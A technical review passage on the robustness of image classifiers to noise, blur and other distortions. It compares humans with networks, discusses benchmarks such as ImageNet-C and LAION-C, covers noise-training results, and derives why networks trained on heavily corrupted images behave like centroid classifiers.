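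The principal-component test is also limited because most of the 500 directions with the most variation still contain little of it. In CIFAR-10 images, 216 components hold 95% of the variance. Fawzi and colleagues found that the difference between two random images had only about 1% of its squared length in their 200 sensitive directions, compared with 6% for random noise. This suggests that changes in the directions in which photographs differ most are relatively unlikely to alter the classification. The boundary may be closest in directions of intermediate variation, such as fine edges and textures, which images contain in small amounts and networks use to tell classes apart. Restricting perturbations to successive narrow bands of principal components would test this.

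## Image classifiers and people tested on distorted images

The smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label is often too faint for people to notice. Blur, fog and heavy noise alter a photograph far more, and human accuracy is a useful standard for judging classifiers on these distortions. If most people can still name the object in a distorted photograph, the photograph contains enough information to identify it, and a classifier that gets it wrong has failed to use that information.

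### The same task for people and networks

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. ImageNet's classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers grouped some of them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. A network's answer was the category whose classes had the highest total probability. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

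People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern for another 200. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The brief exposure and the noise pattern limit feedback from later to earlier stages of the visual system, and the three networks have no such feedback. Twelve experiments, most with five or six people each, produced 82,880 answers.

Each experiment used one of twelve distortions. Some distortions changed the colours, lowered the contrast, rotated the image, blurred it or kept only its fine detail. Others added noise, altered the waves that make up the image or scrambled its structure. Eight of the twelve had seven or eight levels of strength.

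People and networks classified greyscale images and images with reversed colours about equally well. People did better with all the other distortions, slightly better for low contrast and much better for noise, blur, rotation and scrambling. The networks' accuracy fell rapidly as the distortions grew stronger.

In the noise experiment, the researchers converted images to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30%, which left pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65. They then added an independent value to each pixel, drawn uniformly between $-w$ and $w$. At $w = 0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.06$, about a fifth of the reduced pixel range, and people still answered correctly 75% of the time.

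### Answers that narrow to a few categories

Accuracy does not show how the wrong answers are distributed. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with response entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k \log_2 q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the share of all answers that name category $k$. Entropy is zero if every answer is the same, 2 bits if the answers are split evenly among four categories, and 4 bits if all 16 categories are equally common. If 90% of the answers are "bottle" and the rest are evenly spread, it is 0.86 bits.

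People used the 16 categories about equally often even when the images were hard to recognise. All three networks assigned more of the images to a few categories as the distortions grew stronger. ResNet-152 labelled almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle, much as other networks give pure static a single label. With phase noise, which shifts the waves that make up an image, it used the labels dog and bird more often than the others. The class frequencies in the training set only partly explained these biases.

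Low entropy limits accuracy when the categories are equally common. By the bound of Francazi and colleagues, a network that answers "bottle" 90% of the time can be right on at most 16% of the images. High entropy does not imply accuracy, since random guessing also gives almost 4 bits.

Geirhos and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-50's answers more varied by sampling them from its predicted probabilities, using temperature scaling to spread the probabilities further. At $w = 0.1$, matching people's response entropy reduced the network's accuracy to below 10%.

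They also measured the entropy of the networks' output probabilities, which is high when a network is uncertain. Entropy generally rose with distortion, as expected from Kang and colleagues' account, in which outputs approach a constant. But with uniform noise and with scrambled images, it fell again for all three networks at some of the stronger distortion levels.

### Training on one kind of noise

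Geirhos and colleagues trained new ResNet-50 networks on distorted images to find out whether the networks' weakness came from their architecture or their training data. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people by a large margin on that distortion, so the architecture could use the information that remained in the images. The networks also spread their answers almost evenly over the categories, even at distortion levels where accuracy was low, so losing information does not inevitably narrow the answers to fewer categories.

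The gains from training a network on one distortion rarely carried over to others, and the training sometimes made performance on them worse. In the clearest example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa.

Training on more distortions helped little with distortions that were left out. Two further networks were each trained on eight of the nine kinds of image in the experiment, counting undistorted colour photographs as one kind. One was trained without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the eight kinds in their training, but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise. A network trained only on the missing noise scored above 70%.

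Geirhos and colleagues say that uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, but they tested people only on uniform noise and compared the two informally. *DistortBench* (2026) offers slight support for the similarity. When asked to name the distortion in an image, a panel of three people identified white noise in 6 of 16 cases and impulse noise (another name for salt-and-pepper noise) in 3 of 6. These samples are tiny, and people may have given wrong answers without confusing the two kinds of noise.

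The two kinds of noise are very different for a program that reads pixel values. Salt-and-pepper noise that affects 20% of pixels moves those pixels by about 0.5 and leaves the others exactly right. Its root mean square size is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.22.$$

Uniform noise with $w = 0.35$ has nearly the same size, 0.20, but it alters every pixel and makes none pure black or white. A network could handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring black and white pixels, but that rule does not help with uniform noise, which requires averaging over neighbouring pixels. This could explain the failure, although the experiment did not examine which rules the networks had learned.

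### ImageNet-C and its error measure

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which gave researchers a common set of distortions for comparing methods of improving robustness. It applies 15 distortions at five strengths to the ImageNet test photographs. The distortions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. ImageNet networks with different seeds varied widely in accuracy on ImageNet-C.

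Some distortions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for distortion $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error of network $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

A classifier's corruption error on a distortion is its error rate divided by AlexNet's. Under Gaussian noise, for example, a ResNet-50 mislabels 70.7% of images and AlexNet mislabels 88.6%, so the ResNet-50's corruption error is 80%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 distortions, usually given as a percentage.

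Using AlexNet as the reference affects how much each distortion counts. Raising accuracy by 5 percentage points lowers the corruption error by 5.6 points for Gaussian noise but by 8.8 for changed brightness, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to using any network as the reference, because the scale then reflects that network's peculiarities. They instead measure a distortion's difficulty by how much it lowers people's accuracy.

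Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks' relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy they lose when images are distorted. They found almost no change between AlexNet and ResNets, although ResNets are much more accurate on ordinary photographs.

### When noise training carries over

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used ImageNet-C to challenge the conclusion that training on noise helps only with the same noise. They took a ResNet-50 trained on clean images and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. A noise standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five corruption strengths.

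| Distortion | Ordinary training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 57% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% |
| All 15 distortions | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| The 12 distortions other than noise | 42.3% | 47.1% |

Accuracy on clean photographs fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training on one kind of noise more than doubled accuracy on another, impulse noise, the result that conflicts most directly with the earlier experiment. Accuracy on the 12 distortions other than noise rose less, by about 5 points on average.

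Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Rusak and colleagues kept half of the training images clean and started from a network that already recognised objects, while Geirhos and colleagues trained from random weights. When Rusak and colleagues also trained from random weights, their results were worse.

Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure partly to much stronger noise, but the noise was much stronger in only some of the training images used by Geirhos and colleagues. Relative to the reduced contrast of those images, the noise had a standard deviation of $w/(0.3\sqrt3)$, which reaches 1.7 at the strongest level before clipping to valid pixel values. The noise of Rusak and colleagues had an effective standard deviation of about 0.35 after clipping. By this measure, three of the eight levels in the earlier experiment were much stronger, one was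 similar, and four were weaker or had no noise.

Training on many milder distortions gave further evidence that robustness can carry over to a new one. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of a set of distortions, then tested them on the one left out. When that was impulse noise, accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for an ordinary network. These networks had still trained on two other kinds of noise, whereas Geirhos and colleagues' networks had trained on only one other kind.

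The distribution of the noise matters as well as its strength. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the most damaging noise it could, with each pixel's noise independent of its neighbours'. Gaussian noise typically changed an ordinary ResNet-50's label at a length of 39.0, or about 0.10 per pixel value. Uniform noise did so at almost exactly the same length, but the generated noise did so at only about 16.

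Training the classifier against this generator raised the Gaussian noise length to 136.7, compared with 74.8 for training on Gaussian noise. Accuracy on the 12 distortions other than noise rose only slightly, from 47.1% to 47.7%.

### Why noise training helps with some distortions and hurts with others

Noise training did not help with fog or low contrast. Yin and colleagues explain this in terms of frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is how often it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Most of the variation in photographs is at low frequencies, while independent noise has the same average strength at every frequency.

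A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ frequency components per colour, and the nine lowest hold only 0.9% of the noise's squared length. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 has a total length of 5.5, but a length of 0.5 in those components. Training on noisy images makes fine detail unreliable but leaves the broad pattern almost intact. This encourages a network to depend on low frequencies, which are the ones that fog and low contrast mainly alter.

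Yin and colleagues tested how sensitive image classifiers are to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one.

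They also trained networks on filtered images without added noise. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, and a high-pass filter removes low ones. If the explanation is right, training on low-pass filtered images should have effects similar to noise training, and training on high-pass filtered images should have the opposite effects. The table gives accuracy on distorted ImageNet photographs.

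| Distortion | Ordinary training | Noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

All the changes are in the expected direction. Noise training reduced accuracy on fog by about 10 points in the experiment by Yin and colleagues but by only 2 in the one by Rusak and colleagues, perhaps because the latter kept half the training images clean. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C's stored JPEG files and Yin and colleagues applied the distortions without compressing the images again.

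Adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case perturbations, can cause larger losses in accuracy. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way scored 5.8% on fog, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary network, and 29.1% on ImageNet-C overall, compared with 39.2%. But Ford and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images.

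Frequency alone does not explain how well a network handles a distortion. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a CIFAR-10 network on it. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves but worse at recognising objects in fog. Its accuracy in the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry so much of the information in photographs. The noise also lacked the specific combinations of waves that make up fog.

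Training on varied images avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment, which applies a mixture of image transformations, raised average accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 86%, compared with 83% for noise training. It helped with every distortion except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed brightness and contrast changes from the training transformations.

### How close models have come to people

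Networks caught up with people on many of these tests within three years. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or exceeded people on most sets. Training set size had the largest effect. Models trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than similar models trained on the usual number, about 1 million.

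People again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so the study does not show that models would outperform people who had more time to look. Xu and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people often still outperformed models on strongly blurred images.

In a newer test, *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave people more time and designed six less familiar distortions, which should be rare even in training sets collected from the web. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 16 categories. Nineteen people each saw 600 images, for 2.5 seconds each. The table gives accuracy averaged over five distortion strengths, with the best person and best listed model chosen separately for each distortion.

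| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Shifted strips and colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Patches from other images | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

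The best single model, a vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%, and the best people 55.2%. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

Most of the models' overall lead comes from the last three rows, so its size depends on which distortions were chosen. On the first three, the best models and the best people were about equal. Each person saw only two distortions, with 300 images for each, so an individual score has a standard error of about 3 points. The best person's lead of 4.4 points on mosaics could therefore be luck.

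GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person's score. These models are several generations older than the leading models of late 2026, so current systems can probably do better.

General-purpose models can still be fragile when a task depends on fine detail. *Losing the Plot* (2025) tested models on questions about charts, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under strong motion blur and 51% under strong defocus blur. Models also kept answering, often wrongly, when people could hardly read the charts. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a possible cause that Bao and colleagues found in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. As distortion grows, the internal features of different images become more alike, whether or not the images belong to the same class.

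Similar accuracy does not mean that people and models make the same mistakes. Error consistency measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of images on which they are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, then $p_e = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. An observed share of 0.70 would give $\kappa = 0.375$.

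On LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45. No two participants saw the same image, so the study could not measure error consistency between people. The 2021 data allow that comparison, and Xu and colleagues found that no model's errors matched people's as closely as people's errors matched each other's.

### Have the models already seen these distortions?

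Modern training sets contain many noisy, blurred and compressed pictures from the web, so distortions that were unfamiliar to earlier ImageNet networks may be familiar to newer models. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests how these models handle unfamiliar inputs. They easily found pictures with similar distortions in LAION, a large public collection of web images. ImageNet-C was also closer to LAION than LAION-C was, at about 40 units compared with 70 on a standard measure of distance between sets of image features.

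As a third piece of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's, the LAION-C paper notes that models score lower on LAION-C. This evidence is weaker than the other two pieces, because a distortion can also lower scores by destroying information, and people found the LAION-C images hard too.

Training on a distortion can greatly improve a classifier's accuracy on it. When Li and colleagues trained a large vision transformer further on images with the LAION-C distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Exposure to noisy and blurred images during web-scale training could similarly account for much of the progress on those distortions.

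It is less likely to explain all of that progress, because the best models also matched or beat people on the new distortions. Some of these distortions may still resemble something in training. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, which could help when shapes or patches cover an object. BEiT-v2 also learned this way, but it scored 43.8% on patches from other images and only 11.8% on geometric shapes. Li and colleagues suggest that models may also identify covered objects from the visible background, which would raise accuracy without making the models better at recognising the objects themselves.

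How much of the improvement comes from distortions the model saw in training remains unknown, because Li and colleagues did not test this directly. A direct test would involve training the same model on a web-scale collection with and without its distorted pictures, then comparing the two versions on ImageNet-C.

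## Networks trained on heavily corrupted images

Researchers usually train on distorted images to improve accuracy on distorted images. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) instead trained networks on images too noisy for people to recognise, then tested them on clean ones. The clean images were out of distribution because the training distribution almost never produced one.

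### Two kinds of corruption

Replacement noise discards each pixel value with probability $p$ and puts a random value in its place. If $x_j$ is the original value of pixel $j$ and $u_j$ is the random one, the corrupted value is

$$\tilde x_j = \begin{cases} x_j & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ u_j & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

Additive noise changes every pixel by mixing its value with a random value $\xi_j$, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

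$$\tilde x_j = (1-p)\,x_j + p\,\xi_j.$$

Unlike the Gaussian noise in earlier experiments, this corruption fades the image as the noise grows. At $p = 0.9$, the noise is nine times as strong as the image if the pixel values of both start with variance 1. In both formulas, $p = 0$ leaves the image clean and $p = 1$ leaves only noise.

The main experiment applied replacement noise to three greyscale image datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. At each noise level, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a newly corrupted copy of 54,210 images, and kept the labels correct.

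When noise replaced 80% of the pixels in the training images, accuracy on clean test images was still about 70% or higher on all three collections. Accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing even when noise replaced more than 90% of the pixels.

Thousands of corrupted images together contain a lot of usable information, even though each one contains little. Each class had 5,421 training images, so at $p = 0.9$ each pixel kept its original value in about 542 of them. If a pixel's average brightness differs by 0.5 between two classes, the noise shrinks that difference to 0.05, which is still well above the random error of about 0.006.

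### How a wide network arrives at class averages

A network does not explicitly compute these averages, so Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived what it learns from the theory of very wide networks. The theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the output for another:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\nabla_\theta f$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) proves that, as the layers become infinitely wide, this kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant during training. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, fully trained under squared error, gives the same outputs as kernel regression.

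Kernel regression predicts a label for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. For $n$ examples, the score of class $i$ is

$$f_i(x) = \sum_{a=1}^{n}\sum_{b=1}^{n} \Theta(x, \tilde x_a)\,\big[\Theta^{-1}\big]_{ab}\,y_{ib},$$

where $y_{ib}$ is 1 if example $b$ belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. The inverse of the kernel matrix corrects for similarities among the training examples themselves.

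Start with pure noise, $p = 1$. All training examples then come from the same distribution, whatever their labels, so they are interchangeable. Apart from small random variations, the kernel has one value for an example paired with itself and another for any two different examples. If the first value exceeds the second by $r$, and the $K$ classes are equally common, the prediction simplifies to

$$f_i(x) = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{r}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \Theta(x, \tilde x_a)\left(y_{ia} - \frac1K\right).$$

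Each example of class $i$ raises the score for that class, and each example of another class lowers it slightly. The test image is equally similar to all the examples, so the contributions cancel and every class has the same score.

Now let a small share $1-p$ of the original images survive. Tahmassebpur and colleagues scale each clean image so that its pixel values have mean 0 and mean square 1, and scale the noise in the same way. The expected overlap between the test image and a training example then rises from zero to

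$$(1-p)\,\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j\,x_{aj},$$

where $x_{aj}$ is pixel $j$ of the clean version of example $a$. In a fully connected network, the kernel depends on two inputs only through their lengths and their overlap. To a first approximation, each layer just multiplies the change in overlap by a constant that is the same for every example.

Class differences in relations between pixels have a much smaller effect, because both pixels must survive. At $p = 0.9$, a single pixel survives 10% of the time, but a given pair survives only 1%. Class differences in the average value of each pixel are therefore the first to emerge from the noise.

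Adding up the contributions of all the examples gives the leading-order formula:

$$f_i(x) \approx c + B\,(1-p)\,\frac{n}{K}\left[\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j\big(\bar x_j^{(i)} - \bar x_j\big)\right] + A\sqrt{\frac{n/K}{d}}\;\hat\xi_i.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all classes. The class centroid $\bar x^{(i)}$ is the average of the clean training images of class $i$, and $\bar x$ is the average of all training images. The bracket measures how well the test image matches what distinguishes the class from the overall average. Its coefficient is proportional to the surviving share $1-p$ and to the number of examples per class, $n/K$, because the examples' contributions add up in the same direction.

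The last term is random, and $\hat\xi_i$ is a Gaussian value with variance 1. The term arises because the test image overlaps by chance with the noise in each training example. These overlaps are each about $1/\sqrt d$ in size and vary in sign, so their sum grows only with the square root of $n/K$.

Depth, activation function and noise distribution affect only $A$, $B$ and $c$. Without the random term, the network chooses the class whose centroid has the largest overlap with the test image. Subtracting $\bar x$ shifts all the scores equally, so it does not affect this choice. Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this a nearest-class-mean rule, although the class with the largest overlap is guaranteed to be the nearest only if the centroids have equal lengths.

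### An example with four pixels

Suppose that each of two classes has two clean training images of four pixels, with values of 1 for bright and −1 for dark.

| Class | Training images | Centroid | Centroid minus overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 0, −1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5, −1) |
| B | (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1) |

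For the new image $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$, the score for class A is

$$\tfrac14\big[(-1)(0.5) + (1)(0) + (1)(0.5) + (-1)(-1)\big] = 0.25,$$

and the score for class B is −0.25. The rule chooses A, mainly because the last pixel is dark in both A images and bright in both B images.

If each training pixel is replaced, with probability 0.9, by a random value with mean 0 and variance 1, about 66% of the corrupted images keep none of their four original pixels. The expected gap between the two scores falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and noise in the class averages adds a random error of about $0.71/\sqrt m$ for $m$ corrupted images per class. A classifier that uses these averages has about a 76% chance of labeling the new image correctly with 100 images per class, and about a 99% chance with 1,000.

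### How closely real networks follow the rule

To test the formula, Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 units per hidden layer on 4,000 images, using squared error and a smooth activation function. For each collection, they fitted a single value of $A$, $B$ and $c$. At $p = 0.97$, the average outputs of 5,000 networks matched the formula almost exactly across all test images and classes. With its random term, the formula also reproduced the fall in accuracy as $p$ rose from about 0.9 to 1. Additive noise gave similar results, and deeper ReLU networks broadly followed the same pattern.

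Below about $p = 0.9$, the networks were more accurate than the formula predicted, so the centroid rule alone cannot explain the accuracy of about 70% at $p = 0.8$. The theory also describes the networks in that experiment less exactly, because they used raw pixel values, cross-entropy and many more training images.

The formula predicts how much data the networks need. The squared ratio of the centroid term to the random term, known as the signal-to-noise ratio, is proportional to

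$$(1-p)^2\, d\,\frac{n}{K}.$$

Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the surviving share, so keeping the same ratio requires four times as many training images. Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked the effects of $n$ and $d$ at $p = 0.97$. On logarithmic axes, the measured ratio rose with $nd$ at a slope of 1.03, close to the predicted 1.

Enlarging MNIST images from 28 by 28 to as many as 64 by 64 pixels increased $d$. The larger images contain no more detail, but each new pixel receives its own noise. The network can average this noise across neighbouring pixels, so the improvement comes from repeated measurements of the same shape.

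The derivation also assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every class. At $p = 0.9$, a difference of 0.06 between the average replacement values of two classes would have as much effect as a difference of 0.5 between their clean averages. A network could then learn to classify the noise. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) found this problem in classifiers trained on recordings whose background noise depended on the class. These classifiers were much more accurate on similarly noisy test recordings than on clean ones. Adding noise from every other class to each training recording closed the gap when the true noise was available, and narrowed it in a more practical version.

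### Noise in both training and test images

In a separate MNIST experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted the training and test images independently, with replacement shares $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$. They drew new noise each time they used a training image. For a given level of test noise, accuracy was highest when the training noise was about equally strong. But every network did best on clean test images, however noisy its training images were.

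Both results also occur in a linear classifier with two features and two classes, labeled +1 and −1. The first feature, a broad shape, equals the label plus natural variation with standard deviation 1. The second, a fine detail, equals 0.2 times the label plus natural variation with standard deviation 0.1. The best weight for each feature is proportional to the difference between its class averages divided by its total variance, including any added noise.

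Without noise, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 20, because the fine detail is small but reliable. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to both features changes the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of weights.

| Weights chosen for | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 99% | 60% |
| Noisy inputs | 86% | 77% |

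A classifier trained with too little noise depends on details that the test noise hides, while one trained with too much ignores details that are still visible in the test images. A classifier trained on noisy inputs still does better on clean inputs than on noisy ones, because removing the noise removes a source of error.

If the test noise is unknown, Tahmassebpur and colleagues recommend replacing about 65% of the pixels during training. They chose this value because average accuracy over all test noise levels from 0 to 1 was highest for networks trained near $p_{\text{train}} = 0.65$. The average weights heavy and light noise equally, so less training noise is better when the test noise is expected to be mostly light. The best value may also differ for other images and networks.

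### Mild noise as a regulariser

Researchers already knew that mild training noise can improve a network's accuracy on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this as a form of regularisation. Suppose that a network with output $f(x)$ trains under squared error, with independent noise of small standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each input value. Expanding $f$ around the clean input and averaging over the noise gives, to order $\sigma^2$, a loss equivalent to

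$$\text{ordinary loss} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\times\,\text{average of } \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2.$$

The expansion also produces a term that depends on the curvature of $f$, but this term almost vanishes near the best solution because the output there is close to the average label for each input. The remaining penalty is smaller for functions whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. It also applies in directions in which clean data do not vary, so noise can correct weights that ordinary training leaves unchanged.

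Bishop's result holds only for small noise. For linear regression, though, adding noise is exactly equivalent to weight decay at any noise level, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes.

The linear case also connects mild noise to the centroid rule. Train a linear model with additive noise of share $p$ and average the squared error over the noise. The best weights for class $i$ are

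$$w_i = (1-p)\Big[(1-p)^2 S + p^2 I\Big]^{-1}\,\frac{1}{K}\big(\bar x^{(i)} - \bar x\big),$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the clean images, which records how pixel values vary together, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $p$ is small, $S$ dominates in most directions, and its inverse adjusts the weights for correlations between pixels. The term $p^2 I$ acts as a mild penalty. When $p$ is close to 1, this term dominates instead, and the weights become proportional to the centroid minus the overall average. The centroid rule is thus the limit of very strong regularisation.

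This formula may also explain why the rule begins to fail around $p = 0.9$. Suppose the scaled 784-pixel images have a variance of 78 along their main direction. At $p = 0.97$, the image term in that direction is $0.03^2 \times 78 \approx 0.07$, far below the noise term of 0.94. At $p = 0.9$, the two are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.81. At $p = 0.8$, the image term is about five times as large as the noise term, so correlations between pixels can influence the weights.

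### Colour images and convolutional networks

Tahmassebpur and colleagues report no tests on colour images or convolutional networks. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues provide the closest evidence in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with much milder noise, corrupting between 0 and 100% of the training images, and ran each experiment ten times. One type of noise was salt-and-pepper noise, a form of replacement noise.

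When this noise affected 20% of the pixels in every test image, networks trained only on clean images had an accuracy of about 25%. Corrupting 10 to 20% of the training images in the same way raised accuracy to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 92% to 91%, even with larger shares of noisy training images. With strong Gaussian noise or blur, accuracy on clean images fell further as the share of corrupted training images grew.

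These networks cannot have used the centroid rule, because CIFAR-10 centroids contain too little information for 91% accuracy. In Borji and Lin's template experiment, matching test images to averages of the real training images was less than 30% accurate on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, this kind of matching reaches about 82% after adjusting for overall brightness. *t-SNE-CUDA* (2018) found that CIFAR-10 images with similar pixel values often belong to different classes, while MNIST digits with similar values usually belong to the same class. A fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with almost all pixels replaced would therefore probably do much worse than the networks trained on digits.

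Tahmassebpur and colleagues expect their argument to extend to other architectures with a kernel limit in which pure-noise examples are interchangeable. The resulting rule could differ in a convolutional network, whose shared filters may compare patterns across positions as well as pixel by pixel.

Convolutional networks use class averages in some circumstances. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on clean CIFAR-10 images first rely on simple statistics, such as the means and covariances of pixel values, and use more complex relations among pixels only later in training. Very heavy noise hides those complex relations and leaves mainly the means.

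Replacing pixels at random weakens complex relations between images and labels more than simple ones. Replacing each pixel with probability $p = 10/11$ weakens the information in single pixels by a factor of 11, in pairs by 121 and in groups of three by 1,331. By contrast, adding ten randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one weakens every relation by a factor of 11, so complex relations remain as strong relative to simple ones as before. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports over 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this ratio.
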